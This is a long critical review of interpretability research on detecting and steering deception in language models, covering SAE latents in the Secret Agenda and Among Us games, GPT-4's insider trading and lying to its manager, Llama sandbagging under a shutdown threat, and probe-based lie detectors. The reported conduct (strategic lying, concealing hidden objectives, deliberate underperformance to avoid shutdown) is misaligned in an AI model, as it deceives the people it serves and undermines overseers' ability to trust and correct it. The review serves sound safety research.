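A deception latent can fail to fire during a lie for several reasons, and the study that started the dispute provides little evidence to distinguish them. In September 2025, DeLeeuw and colleagues reported on a game that rewards language models for lying. They checked whether latents with labels such as "deception" fired while Gemma lied, and whether steering similar latents stopped Llama from lying. The latents mostly didn't fire, and the steering mostly didn't work. They conclude that automatic labels don't help detect or control deception, though they describe the findings as preliminary despite using the word "blind" in their title. The game does produce lies, but the latent readings are hard to interpret without readings from honest answers for comparison.

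### The game

Secret Agenda resembles the party game Secret Hitler. Three of the five players are Liberals, one is a Fascist and one is the Fascist Leader. The Fascists win if the players elect the Leader as president before ten rounds have passed. The researchers give the model under test one long prompt containing the rules and a transcript they wrote in advance, which covers five rounds and the start of a sixth. In the transcript the model is the Fascist Leader and has just become the candidate. One player asks which party it belongs to and warns that silence will count as an admission. Another asks it to reassure everyone that it is a Liberal. The model then writes its speech.

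According to the rules, deception in official speeches is illegal, but nobody enforces this law, the system can't detect who is lying, and a new president can pardon offenders. The prompt also opens with an instruction to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that this primes the models, so the results don't show how often models would lie without such encouragement.

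For each speech, they recorded whether the model lied about its faction. All 38 models lied at least once. The frontier models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, lied every time. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with 2 lies in 10 trials. But each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and a rate of 100% means little for the least tested models, since a model that lies half the time has a one in four chance of lying in both of two trials. The researchers acknowledge that most of their samples are too small for statistical significance. They also lost some trial records when HuggingChat closed.

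Capable models seem to know that their false claims are false. In its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro considered dodging the question, then decided to claim to be a Liberal because nobody could verify it. It is harder to tell whether small models are lying. Before the transcript begins, the prompt includes a sample turn in which "you" are a Liberal, and DeLeeuw and colleagues report that smaller models were often confused about their role. A model that took its role from the sample would be mistaken rather than lying. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, at one point in its reasoning, mistook its ally, Player 3, for itself.

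At least one part of the scoring is also puzzling. In another version of the game, the factions are Truthers and Liars. Qwen2.5-72B, as leader of the Truthers, claimed to be a Liar, and the researchers treat this as deception. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also claimed to be on the Liars' side, but they present this as an honest admission. Both judgements can be right only if the two models had different roles.

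The lies are strategic, as the researchers call them, only if the model tells them in order to change what the other players believe. Smith and colleagues recommend testing this by changing the scenario to see whether the behaviour changes with what the model believes about its audience. For example, the other players could already know who the Leader is, which would make lying pointless. Renaming the factions from Liberals and Fascists to snails and slugs, as DeLeeuw and colleagues did, doesn't test this.

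### Which Gemma latents fired

DeLeeuw and colleagues found their latents by searching Gemma Scope's labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". Latents 14971 (deception and betrayal), 1741 (political lies), 6442 and 10248 did not fire during most of the lies. Only latent 5665, labelled as being about secrecy in relationships, fired reliably. The result is slightly unclear because an appendix describes 14971, 1741 and 5665 as "consistently flagged", which may refer to the keyword search rather than to firing.

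It is unclear which latents these are. Each dictionary numbers its latents separately, so an index like 14971 identifies a latent only together with a model, a layer and a dictionary size. The appendix names the Gemma Scope family with about 16,000 latents per dictionary, which covers every layer of more than one model. On the label website Neuronpedia, the most likely match for 6442 is in layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, and the most likely match for 5665 is in layer 17 of the same model. But Neuronpedia also has a latent 14971 for layer 7 of Gemma 2 9B, with a label about generalisation and comparison.

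This matters because the researchers seem to have switched dictionaries after their first run. For later notebook tests, they used what they call the IT version, meaning dictionaries for a chat model. If they carried the old index numbers over, they were reading arbitrary latents. Very few latents are active on any one token, so arbitrary latents would look dormant whether or not the model was lying. The researchers don't report in the appendix whether they searched the labels again for the new dictionary. This is only a possibility, but a list of layers would rule it out.

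At least one of the labels is also doubtful. For the likely match to latent 6442, Neuronpedia shows labels from three models. GPT-4o-mini described words related to deception or manipulation, while two Gemini models described text that follows forms of the verb "to be". If the Gemini labels are right, the latent's inactivity has no bearing on deception. A better candidate might have been latent 817 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, which all three labelling models connected with lying or false testimony, but it isn't among the five that DeLeeuw and colleagues single out.

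Their one success is hard to assess as well. On web text, according to Neuronpedia, the likely match for latent 5665 fires on 0.456% of tokens. Suppose it fired at that rate at random, regardless of what the text was about. The chance of at least one firing in a 200-token speech would be

1 − (1 − 0.00456)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.60

Over 1,000 tokens of the prompt it would be 0.99. Real firings tend to cluster, so these figures are too high, but they show why a claim that a latent "fired reliably" needs to include a token position and a strength. The appendix on the latent analysis gives neither. Boosting this latent makes words such as "see" and "notice" more likely, and players in the transcript often talk about observing each other and noticing patterns. Latent 5665 may therefore have responded to the talk of watching and hiding, which would appear even if the model told the truth.

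### What the silence would mean

The game prompt introduces a game of trust and deception, sets out the law against deception and warns that other players may be lying. A latent for deception as a topic should therefore fire somewhere in those rules, before the model writes anything. This makes a latent's activations on the rules and on the speech more informative together than separately.

| On the rules | On the false speech | Likely meaning |
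|---|---|---|
| fires | silent | The latent tracks the topic, and the lie doesn't activate it |
| silent | silent | The latent doesn't track even the topic here, so the label, the layer or the index may be wrong |
| fires | fires | The latent may track the topic, the role, the instruction or the lie |
| silent | fires | The latent is a candidate for the model's own lies |

The pattern in the top row would be good evidence against using topic labels to find lie detectors. The pattern in the row below would show that a particular label had failed, but would leave open what a working deception latent does during a lie. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't distinguish between the two patterns. To support their claim that models lie in ways current SAE features can't detect, they would need something like the top-row pattern, probably for more than five latents.

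The study also lacks a comparison with honest speeches, and the researchers list additional control conditions as future work. The easiest control would be to make the model a Liberal and keep the rest of the prompt the same. The model would then say much the same thing, "I am a Liberal", truthfully. That changes the model's role as well as its honesty, so a careful experiment would also include honest speeches from a Fascist Leader. It should be possible to collect these, since Grok 3 produced eight honest speeches in ten trials. Removing the order to win at all costs might get some from Gemma.

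If the model was Gemma 2 2B, there is another reason to doubt that the readings concern knowing falsehoods. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* tests whether models can lie on request about plain facts. Gemma 2 2B judged 95% of affirmative statements correctly when told to be truthful, and still judged 49% correctly, about chance, when told to answer incorrectly. Gemma 2 9B did much better at reversing its answers, dropping from 98% correct to 16%. A model that can't reliably say the opposite of a fact on request may not be keeping track of a secret role through six rounds of nominations. But playing a part in a story might be easier for a small model than consistently reversing its answers.

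### Reading GPT-4's lies about insider trading

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried the Gemma latents on lies from a better-known experiment. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2024), GPT-4 acts as a trader at a simulated firm that is under pressure to perform. It receives a tip about an unannounced merger and is told that management disapproves of trading on such information. In many runs it breaks the rules by making the trade anyway, then lies about its reason in a report to its manager.

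DeLeeuw and colleagues report that obvious lies in these transcripts did not activate the latents with deception labels. But GPT-4 wrote the transcripts and Gemma only read them, so a latent for Gemma's own lies should not activate on them.

A latent for anyone's act of deceiving should fire if the text reveals the deception. A report that attributes a purchase to market trends looks ordinary to a reader who hasn't seen the tip. The appendix refers only to "deceptive responses" and doesn't specify how much of the earlier conversation Gemma received. If Gemma received only the report, even a good topic latent had no sign of deception to respond to. These readings are therefore compatible with nearly every account of what the latents represent.

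Smith and colleagues cite this scenario as one where their doubt about role-play applies. That doubt is about how to interpret GPT-4's behaviour, and it doesn't affect the point about Gemma, which took no part in the scenario.

### Steering Llama

For the steering tests, DeLeeuw and colleagues used Goodfire's dictionary for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B and the snails-and-slugs version of the game, which avoids political associations. They picked more than 100 latents by hand, with labels about deception, dishonesty, scheming, identity, reporting and concealment. The steering scale runs from −1, which they describe as complete suppression, to +1. Llama generally either kept lying about its faction or stopped making sense. When they steered "tactical deception and misdirection methods", it lied at both −1 and +1. When they steered "Deceptive or manipulative tricks", it lied at −1 and became incoherent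 at +1. Steering latents about identity could reduce it to repeating "I am" and "Who is".

The abstract reports that steering failed to prevent lying. An appendix lists three exceptions:

- Suppressing three latents as far as possible, all at once, occasionally prevented the lie but severely damaged the text.
- Raising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" to the maximum produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.
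- Raising "People falling for deception or trickery" to the maximum made the model lie on prompts where it had otherwise been honest.

The appendix lists these under Gemma Scope, but it then describes identity latents that cause the same repeated phrases as in the Llama tests, so the exceptions probably come from Llama as well.

The result for "People falling for deception or trickery" deserves more attention than it got. In a game where models nearly always lie, raising a deception latent can't make them lie much more often, so a test needs honest prompts to show an increase. The latent's label is about the victims of deception, which sounds like a topic. Perhaps steering the model strongly towards that topic led it to continue the theme by deceiving someone. The researchers don't report how many prompts they tried, or whether steering equally strongly with an unrelated latent ever had the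 same effect. The admissions are similarly odd, because a label about articles and linking words gives no reason to expect them.

The failure of suppression to stop the lies is weaker evidence than it looks, because holding a latent at zero changes nothing if it is already at zero while the model lies. Goodfire's −1 setting may push a latent below zero, which would have some effect but would do more than switch the latent off. Readings of the Llama latents during the unsteered lies would have shown which ones were active and so could be suppressed.

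DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest another way the steering tests could mislead. Latents for deception might be so closely tied to basic functions, or to the ability to play the game at all, that switching them off would make the output incoherent. Some of the incoherent speeches might then be cases where steering did suppress deception latents. That could be true, but a large enough push in almost any direction makes a model's output incoherent, so testing the idea requires steering unrelated latents for comparison.

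*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* compares a deception latent with unrelated latents, using the same Llama model and dictionary. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. A system prompt warned Llama that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent, and its accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. The experimenters steered with 15 latents, including one labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". Setting that latent to −1 recovered 24.7% of the lost accuracy. Setting a latent for probability word problems to −1 recovered 26.3%, and raising one for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%.

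These recoveries may not involve honesty. A recovery of 24.7% corresponds to an accuracy of about 26%, and guessing would score 25% because the questions have four options. A model that deliberately avoids the right answer scores below chance, so scrambling its choices would raise its score to chance. The experimenters suspect that steering may only have added noise. For comparison, adding a sentence to the prompt to tell the model that it was not in an evaluation recovered 83.3%.

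One later experiment did get large effects from latents with suitable labels. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. Their system prompts gave the model a secret word to keep hidden, and a user then asked for it. Turning down the ten latents that appeared most often made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Turning down just two, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", had the same effect, while turning down other pairs made the model reveal the word 45.8% of the time on average.

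Two features of the method explain much of the contrast with Secret Agenda. Lim and colleagues started from latents that were active on the prompt and kept only those that had already flipped an answer under steering. Their formula also multiplies a latent's existing strength, so it has no effect on an inactive one. The control pairs came from the same selected pool, so the 45.8% is a demanding baseline, but the controls don't include random latents. Turning the ten latents up had a less consistent effect. It made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it.

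A model that keeps a password from a user because the system prompt told it to may not have said anything false, but Lim and colleagues count an answer as deceptive whenever it doesn't reveal the word. They have good evidence that latents about secrecy affect whether Qwen keeps a secret. In both studies, latents about secrecy were active when the prompt was about keeping something secret, as topic latents should be.

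### Unlabelled latents on trading prompts

DeLeeuw and colleagues also ran a second trading test, in which they ignored the labels. They ran 149 prompts about insider trading and used fixed rules to sort the responses into those that engaged with the trade and those that refused. They then compared latent strengths across the two groups using heatmaps and t-SNE, a method that plots items with similar profiles close together. The groups separated, so they infer that unlabelled latents, taken together, can help to assess risk even though the labelled ones fail.

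However, a model that agrees to make an illegal trade isn't lying, and it may be entirely open about what it is doing. The latents that best distinguished the groups concern securities and code for trades, as one would expect if one group of responses contains orders to buy shares and the other contains refusals. A search for the word "buy" might separate them nearly as well. Some findings may also be due to chance, since in a dictionary of 65,536 latents, about 66 would pass a test at the 0.001 level even if none were related to the responses.

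The study therefore doesn't support the contrast between labelled and unlabelled latents, because it tested the labelled ones on detecting lies and the unlabelled ones on detecting compliance with a request. A fair comparison would test both on the same lies and honest answers. The researchers concede that their sorting rules and the single financial setting limit how far the result generalises. Their broader idea may still be right, since Moustafa and colleagues found that a whole dictionary's latents detect lies about as well as the raw activations do.

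### Later experiments with honest comparisons

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the Gemma readings by early December 2026. The closest studies use different kinds of deception, but they provide some of what Secret Agenda lacks.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* tests Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on truthful, neutral and deceptive versions of each prompt. It takes all its readings at the last token before the model answers "True" or "False". Average latent strengths were similar under truthful and neutral prompts but shifted substantially under deceptive ones, most of all in early to middle layers.

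This doesn't support the labels, because the researchers selected latents by the size of the change. It also doesn't isolate lying, because the instruction changes along with the answers. The averages also mix lies with honest answers. Gemma 2 9B still answered 44% of negated statements correctly under the deceptive prompt. Comparing the answers that followed that prompt with those that didn't would have held the instruction constant.

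Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, intervened in the same setting, on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They ranked latents first by how closely their directions lined up with a probe for truth, then by how much a small change in each latent's strength would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". Removing latents that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of latents that ranked high only on the first list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model kept giving valid answers, unlike Llama in many of the Secret Agenda tests.

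A researcher who chooses latents for their effect can thus find some that influence false answers. But the model didn't become honest. In a run on 800 statements, removing the latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy under the deceptive prompt did not rise above its original 40%. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the latents carry evidence for answering "True". Removing them therefore corrects lies about false statements but also turns correct answers about true statements into lies. If DeLeeuw and colleagues had happened to find latents like these, counting prevented lies could have made the latents appear to control deception.

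For Llama, *43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession* shows how much the choice of tokens can matter. It uses the same layer-50 dictionary on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective and conceal it. The data are 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompt, one concealing the objective and one confessing it. When activations were averaged over the response alone, 43 of the 65,536 latents tested were reportedly stronger during concealment, after correction for multiple tests. The difference vanished when the average covered the whole conversation. Including the long Secret Agenda prompt in an average could hide a signal in a short speech in the same way.

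These latents don't look like lie detectors, however. One fires on stock phrases in which an assistant describes itself as an AI language model, and another on replies that open by praising the question. The second latent also distinguished the two kinds of response in the original Llama, which had no hidden objective. The difference there was about half as large, so at least that much must come from the wording. The statistics also need some care, because one of the five latents listed as significant has a p-value above the stated cutoff. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's results challenge Secret Agenda more directly, since some latents with deception labels did separate impostors from crewmates in their game.

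## Latents chosen by contrast and tested in the game Among Us

In April 2025, five months before the Secret Agenda report, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso published an experiment that used honest and dishonest prompts to choose ten latents. They then measured how well each latent separated impostors from crewmates in Among Us. Two did so very well, including one labelled "Acts of deception and dishonesty". This result conflicts with the Secret Agenda report much less than it seems to, because the scores measure a player's role rather than its lies, and neither team reported reading the Llama latents in Secret Agenda.

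### The game

Among Us is a computer game set on a spaceship. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso extended an existing text version in which language models play, usually as five crewmates against two impostors. The crewmates win if they finish all their tasks or vote out both impostors. The impostors win if they kill enough crewmates to make the two sides equal in number, or if 50 time steps pass.

At each step, a player reads its recent observations, writes a summary and a private plan, and chooses one action from a list. Any player can move, speak or report a body, but only impostors can kill, fake a task or travel through vents. When somebody reports a body or presses the emergency button, the players discuss for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject.

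In one example, Llama 3.3 70B, playing an impostor that had just killed another player, called an emergency meeting to create confusion. In another, it said at a meeting that the orange player had gone to the weapons room and seemed to disappear, and asked whether anyone had seen them since. That remark casts suspicion on orange but could be entirely true.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 400 games with Llama and Microsoft's Phi-4, 100 for each of the four ways to assign the models to the two sides. Llama did better than Phi-4 as an impostor and worse as a crewmate. A model that plays an impostor well presumably keeps track of being one. It is less certain that the small Gemma models in Secret Agenda kept track of their roles.

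### Choosing latents by contrast

To choose latents by contrast, an experimenter collects two sets of text that differ in the property of interest and looks for the latents that differ most between them. DeLeeuw and colleagues did this in their insider-trading test by averaging each latent's strength over each group and ranking latents by the size of the gap:

gapᵢ = | mean of fᵢ in group A − mean of fᵢ in group B |

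Golechha and Garriga-Alonso chose latents with a tool from Goodfire, the company that made the Llama dictionaries. According to Goodfire's *Accessing Features*, the tool takes two sets of conversations and by default returns five latents for each. The two sets came from DishonestQA, which combines the questions and answers from TruthfulQA with a system prompt instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. This produced five "honest" latents and five "dishonest" ones.

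This method doesn't rely on labels, so it could in principle find an own-lie latent that a labeller had called "promotional language". But it finds whatever differs between the two sets. In the insider-trading test, it returned latents about trading. In DishonestQA, one difference is the instruction, which contains the word "honest" in one set and "dishonest" in the other. A latent that responds to being told to lie would rank high even if it doesn't respond to lying.

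Several of the chosen labels fit that explanation. One describes an assistant explaining that it cannot deceive, and another describes an assistant encouraging honesty when a user asks for help with deception. Both seem to describe reactions to a request. The answers were also prewritten ones from TruthfulQA, so the model whose latents the tool compared had not chosen to tell any of the falsehoods.

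If Goodfire's tool ranks latents by average gap, it would also rank a latent that rises from 10 to 15 under the dishonest prompt above one that rises from 0 to 2 on every lie and never fires otherwise. The second would be a much better lie detector.

### The scores

The next step was to score the ten latents on data from Among Us. This is a fairer test than scoring them on DishonestQA, the data used to choose them, because a latent that scored well on DishonestQA by chance would be unlikely to score well on the game data too.

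| Automatic label | Prompt that favoured it | AUROC, impostor against crewmate |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | honest | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | dishonest | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | dishonest | 0.675 |
| Descriptions of deceptive or misleading claims in harmful content | dishonest | 0.638 |
| The assistant explaining its inability to deceive or have human cognitive capabilities | dishonest | 0.526 |
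| The assistant is about to provide factual or educational information | honest | 0.500 |
| The assistant is being transparent about its limitations and uncertainties | honest | 0.500 |
| The assistant should maintain epistemic humility when discussing philosophical questions | honest | 0.500 |
| The assistant should encourage honesty and transparency when users request help with deception | honest | 0.500 |
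| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | dishonest | 0.182 |

The best latent is for promoting honesty, but it isn't clear whether it fired more strongly on impostors or crewmates. It fired more strongly on impostors if Golechha and Garriga-Alonso counted them as the positive cases throughout, or on crewmates if they reversed the scoring for the honesty latents. They probably reversed it, because they describe only the 0.182 result as an inverse relationship. In that case, weak activation of the honesty latent indicates an impostor, but the activation could be weak for many reasons besides lying.

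Four latents scored exactly 0.500, which Golechha and Garriga-Alonso interpret as a failure to generalise. These latents probably never fired. If a latent never fires, every pair of examples is a tie and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. With 1,000 examples of each role, a latent that fires at strengths unrelated to role would typically miss 0.5 by about 0.013, and its AUROC would round to 0.500 about 3% of the time. The probability of four such latents all doing so by chance is roughly one in a million.

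Some of the four latents tested in Among Us were very likely silent too, although all four had been chosen for honesty. Goodfire reports that about 121 of the dictionary's 65,536 latents are active on an average token, or fewer than one in 500. A latent for an assistant that is about to give educational information is unlikely to fire when a player is choosing between the reactor and the cafeteria.

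The latent that scored 0.182 was informative because, in a random pair of one impostor and one crewmate, it was stronger on the crewmate about 82% of the time, counting ties as half. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.818, the third best of the ten, but a researcher would need labelled examples from the game to know to reverse them. Anyone who trusted the latent's label and used high scores to flag impostors would mostly have flagged crewmates.

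Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this latent may respond when the model analyses deception rather than when it deceives. That fits the game, because a crewmate's job in a meeting is to work out who is lying. It also fits the latent's stronger activation under the dishonest prompt in DishonestQA, which is how they found it, since a topic latent could respond to the instruction to be dishonest as well as to crewmates' suspicions. A latent for the model's own lies should not be more active for crewmates, who almost never lie, so this result is good evidence that the latent does not track them.

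This result is weaker evidence that the latent tracks analysis in particular. Impostors also write about deception in their private plans, when they discuss how to blend in and avoid suspicion, and both sides read the same accusations in meetings. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso don't show which words the latent fired on. If they are right, the latent should fire on passages where a player doubts someone else's story, even when that player is an impostor.

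### Role, lies and the text behind the scores

A latent could get any of these scores without responding to lies, because the AUROC measures how well the latent separates impostors from crewmates, and a player's role is easy to tell from the prompt. An impostor's system prompt begins by identifying the player as an impostor and ends with a list of all the impostors. The impostor's available actions include venting and killing, which crewmates can't do. Searching the prompt for "You are an Impostor" would give an AUROC of 1.000, higher than that of any latent in the table.

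In many of its steps, an impostor says nothing to anyone. In the sample transcript that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso print, the impostor is alone in the electrical room and decides to travel through a vent to the security room. It is planning to deceive the crew later, but it hasn't asserted anything, so an own-lie latent should not activate. If the test included steps like this, an own-lie latent would have scored lower for correctly staying inactive.

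Impostors may seldom lie outright, even when they speak. In the text version studied in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they mostly equivocated and rarely made up facts. In such a game, a latent could score 1.000 at identifying impostors and still predict outright lies poorly.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso could have checked this directly. They had GPT-4o-mini rate every game step for lying and deception, and they reported both scores for their probes, but they reported only the score for role for the latents. Hollinsworth and colleagues later sorted statements from the game by role and by whether they were false, for use in testing probes.

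It is also unclear which model wrote the text used to test the latents. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso cite the dictionary release for Llama 3.3 70B, so the latents must come from Llama's activations. But they describe the test data only as Among Us data and don't specify which model played. If they used all 400 games, Phi-4 wrote the impostors' text in half of them, and Llama only read it. There is no reason to expect a latent for Llama's own lies to fire on Phi-4's. If they used only Llama's turns, the text was on-policy and the result is more relevant to lying.

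They don't specify the tokens either. For the probes, they used the last ten tokens of each example. Goodfire's tool for inspecting latents can combine a whole conversation into one number in several ways, by counting the tokens on which a latent fires or by taking its mean, maximum or total strength. Each possible choice of text would support a different conclusion:

- If the scores included the system prompt, a latent could simply have responded to the description of the role.
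- If they covered only the player's reply, that reply still contained its memory and private plan. In the printed sample, the memory begins by stating that the player is an impostor.
- If they covered only the public statement, the result would be more impressive, though the activations on those words could still carry the role forward from the prompt.

In the NeurIPS conference version of their paper, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report that probes kept an AUROC above 0.95 when tested on the deceptive statement alone, without the reasoning before it. They do not claim this for the latents.

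Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their methods might work for uninteresting reasons, such as recognising words associated with impostors and crewmates, and suggest renaming things in the game. Calling the sides "role A" and "role B" would keep the model from relying on what it learned about Among Us from the internet. It would not separate role from lying, because role A players would still have the secret goal and do most of the lying.

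### Steering impostors towards honesty

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso raised the top-scoring honesty latent in Llama 3.3 70B, which should have made impostors confess or at least stop lying if the latent controlled the model's honesty. They also tried several other latents and strengths by hand. Impostors carried on as normal with a little steering and started to hallucinate with more. According to the published abstract, the two latents that were good at detection could not make the model lie less.

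The only steered transcript in the paper is full of talk about honesty. The player says it will be transparent about its character and "HONESTLY" state its own actions, and that honesty is the best "POLY". It also claims that it has played no part in the game yet, and says it hopes to figure out who "the other Impostor" is. So it still seems to regard itself as an impostor, but it talks more about honesty. Steering with a latent for honesty as a topic would have that effect.

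This evidence is weak, however, because Golechha and Garriga-Alonso don't report rates of lying with and without steering or a comparison with unrelated latents. Someone checking by hand could easily miss a modest drop in lying.

A latent can also be useful for reading a model but not for steering it. In experiments on Gemma 2, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes latents that respond to patterns in the input from latents that drive the output. Steering with latents that only respond to the input had little meaningful effect on the text. An honesty latent that distinguishes an impostor's situation from a crewmate's could easily be one of these.

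Goodfire's choice of dictionary may matter too. Its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that small, sparse dictionaries from the middle of a model are better for steering, while classification probably benefits from larger ones nearer either end. But Goodfire built this dictionary with steering in mind, and it works for some things. When the company raised a latent for pirate speech and asked Llama about the Andromeda galaxy, the style changed fully at a strength of about 0.5. Most of the facts were still correct at 0.6, but many were wrong at 1. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found no range of strengths that changed the model's honesty in Among Us while it still made sense.

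### Why Secret Agenda looked different

The two studies agree on steering. Both used Llama 3.3 70B and Goodfire's dictionary, and in both the model kept deceiving until its output became incoherent. DeLeeuw and colleagues also showed that steering could suppress a topic, because turning down a latent for bananas stopped Llama from mentioning them. The conflict is between the Gemma latents that did not activate and the Llama latents that distinguished the roles.

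| | Secret Agenda, Gemma | Secret Agenda, Llama | Among Us, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the researchers chose latents | searched the labels | searched the labels and picked by hand | contrasted honest and dishonest prompts |
| Latents in the dictionary | about 16,000 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Readings during deception | mostly silent | none reported | two strong, four probably silent |
| Honest players for comparison | none | none | crewmates |
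| Steering | none clearly reported | failed | failed |

Without readings from Llama during Secret Agenda, nothing rules out that its deception latents were firing throughout its lies.

A difference in how the researchers measured the latents could account for part of the rest. DeLeeuw and colleagues looked at whether a latent fired, while an AUROC depends on whether it was stronger in one group than in the other. A latent that is usually silent can still score above 0.5. Let p be the share of impostor examples on which it fires. Wherever it is silent, it can at best tie with a crewmate, so

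AUROC ≤ p + (1 − p)/2, and therefore p ≥ 2 × AUROC − 1

The latent for discussion of manipulation and fraud could have scored 0.675 by firing on only 35% of impostor examples, and the one for misleading claims in harmful content could have scored 0.638 by firing on only 28%. If so, DeLeeuw and colleagues could correctly have described either latent as inactive in most cases of deception.

That can't explain the two best latents. To reach 0.851, "Acts of deception and dishonesty" must have fired on at least 70% of impostor examples, and the honesty latent must likewise have fired on at least 93% of the examples from one of the roles. But an example may have included the whole prompt, and a latent counts as active if it fires even once in a long text. The Gemma latents might have passed the same test, since the Secret Agenda rules discuss deception at length.

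The lack of honest players in Secret Agenda probably matters more than any other difference in design. Without honest players for comparison, DeLeeuw and colleagues could not have recognised a latent that fires more strongly when the player is honest, like the one that scored 0.182, or one that fires on everybody but more strongly on liars. A latent for honesty that did not fire during lies would have looked like any other inactive latent. They also searched for keywords such as "deception" and "falsehood", so they would probably have missed the latent that did best in Among Us.

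Otherwise, the difference between searching labels and contrasting prompts explains less than one might expect. The labels of all five dishonest latents returned by the contrast mention deceiving or being misleading, so a keyword search would have found most or all of them. DeLeeuw and colleagues name only a few of the more than 100 Llama latents they steered, and "Acts of deception and dishonesty" may well have been among them. The contrast added a ranking, which picked out ten latents that had already responded to something about dishonest prompts, whereas a label search returns latents that may never fire on an assistant's text.

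Dictionary size seems a less likely explanation. Goodfire's dictionary has four times as many latents as Gemma Scope's, but Llama 3.3 70B's activations are also larger, at 8,192 numbers each. Goodfire therefore has eight latents per number, compared with about seven for Gemma 2 2B and between four and five for Gemma 2 9B. The training text differs more. Goodfire trained on chat conversations, and six of the ten labels describe something an assistant does or should do. Gemma Scope was trained on web pages, which have few examples of that. Llama 3.3 70B is also much larger than the Gemma models, and a larger model may represent its role more clearly.

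The direct test would be to measure how the same Llama latents activate in both Among Us and Secret Agenda. Goodfire has withdrawn the interface that both teams used, but the dictionary is public. Neuronpedia hosts it and can return a latent's activations on any prompt. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso identify their latents by label, not number, so a researcher would probably have to repeat the contrast to find them. The researcher could then measure them on Secret Agenda, with honest speeches for comparison.

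## Classifiers trained to detect lies from latents and from raw activations

Latents that distinguish impostors from crewmates in Among Us may be tracking the role, so their scores don't show whether a model has an internal signal of its own lies. A trained probe is a better way to look for one. It can use every number in an activation or every latent in a dictionary, and it doesn't depend on the latents' automatic labels, though it does need training examples marked as honest or deceptive. If well-controlled probes can't find the model's own lies in the raw activations, a search for a latent that tracks them is unlikely to succeed. Even if they can, an SAE might lose the signal when it encodes the activations into latents.

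### The same probes on activations and on latents

Moustafa and colleagues trained some probes on the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B and others on the 131,072 latents of a Gemma Scope dictionary. The training data was 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of honest answers, fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested the probes on four parts of Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues that collects lies told by open models for different reasons.

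| Test set | The lie | Probe on activations | Probe on latents | Ceiling, activations | Ceiling, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | a false claim about itself, such as being human, made on instruction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gender Secret | a denial of knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about hazardous knowledge | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
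| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | a denial of knowing a hazardous fact | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The scores are AUROCs for logistic regression. To get the ceilings, Moustafa and colleagues appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in the answer "No", and trained a new probe on half of each test set. The gap between the ordinary scores and the ceilings comes mainly from the training data. A probe trained on DolusChat with the same appended question scored no higher than 0.58 on any of the four sets.

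Encoding the activations into latents reduced the probes' performance very little. The ordinary scores are poor evidence for this, because two probes performing at chance would also have similar scores. The ceilings are better evidence, and they differ by at most 0.03. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so differences that small may be noise.

However, the result doesn't show that the latents are meaningful. With 131,072 outputs, even a badly fitted encoder could preserve most of what a linear probe needs. The encoder may be badly fitted here, because the researchers report using layer 31, for which Gemma Scope has no 27B dictionary. Running the same probes on a dictionary with random directions would show how much of the agreement comes from size alone.

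Even the classifier with the best ordinary score would flag too many honest answers to be a good lie detector. On the Convincing Game, the activation probe had an AUROC of 0.67 and caught 93% of the lies at its default threshold. Every lie it flagged scored higher than every honest answer it didn't flag, so if it wrongly flagged a share p of the honest answers, its AUROC must be at least 0.93 × (1 − p). It must therefore have wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the honest answers.

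Moustafa and colleagues also repeatedly found a direction that separates lies from honest answers and removed it from the activations. The scores stayed within 0.02 of ordinary logistic regression. They infer that the deception signal is partly spread over several directions. If so, a single latent would capture only some of it. But this is weak evidence about how the model represents lies, because a probe trained on 1,000 examples can find many directions that separate lies from honest answers, including some that have nothing to do with lying.

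### Why some probes rank lies below honest answers

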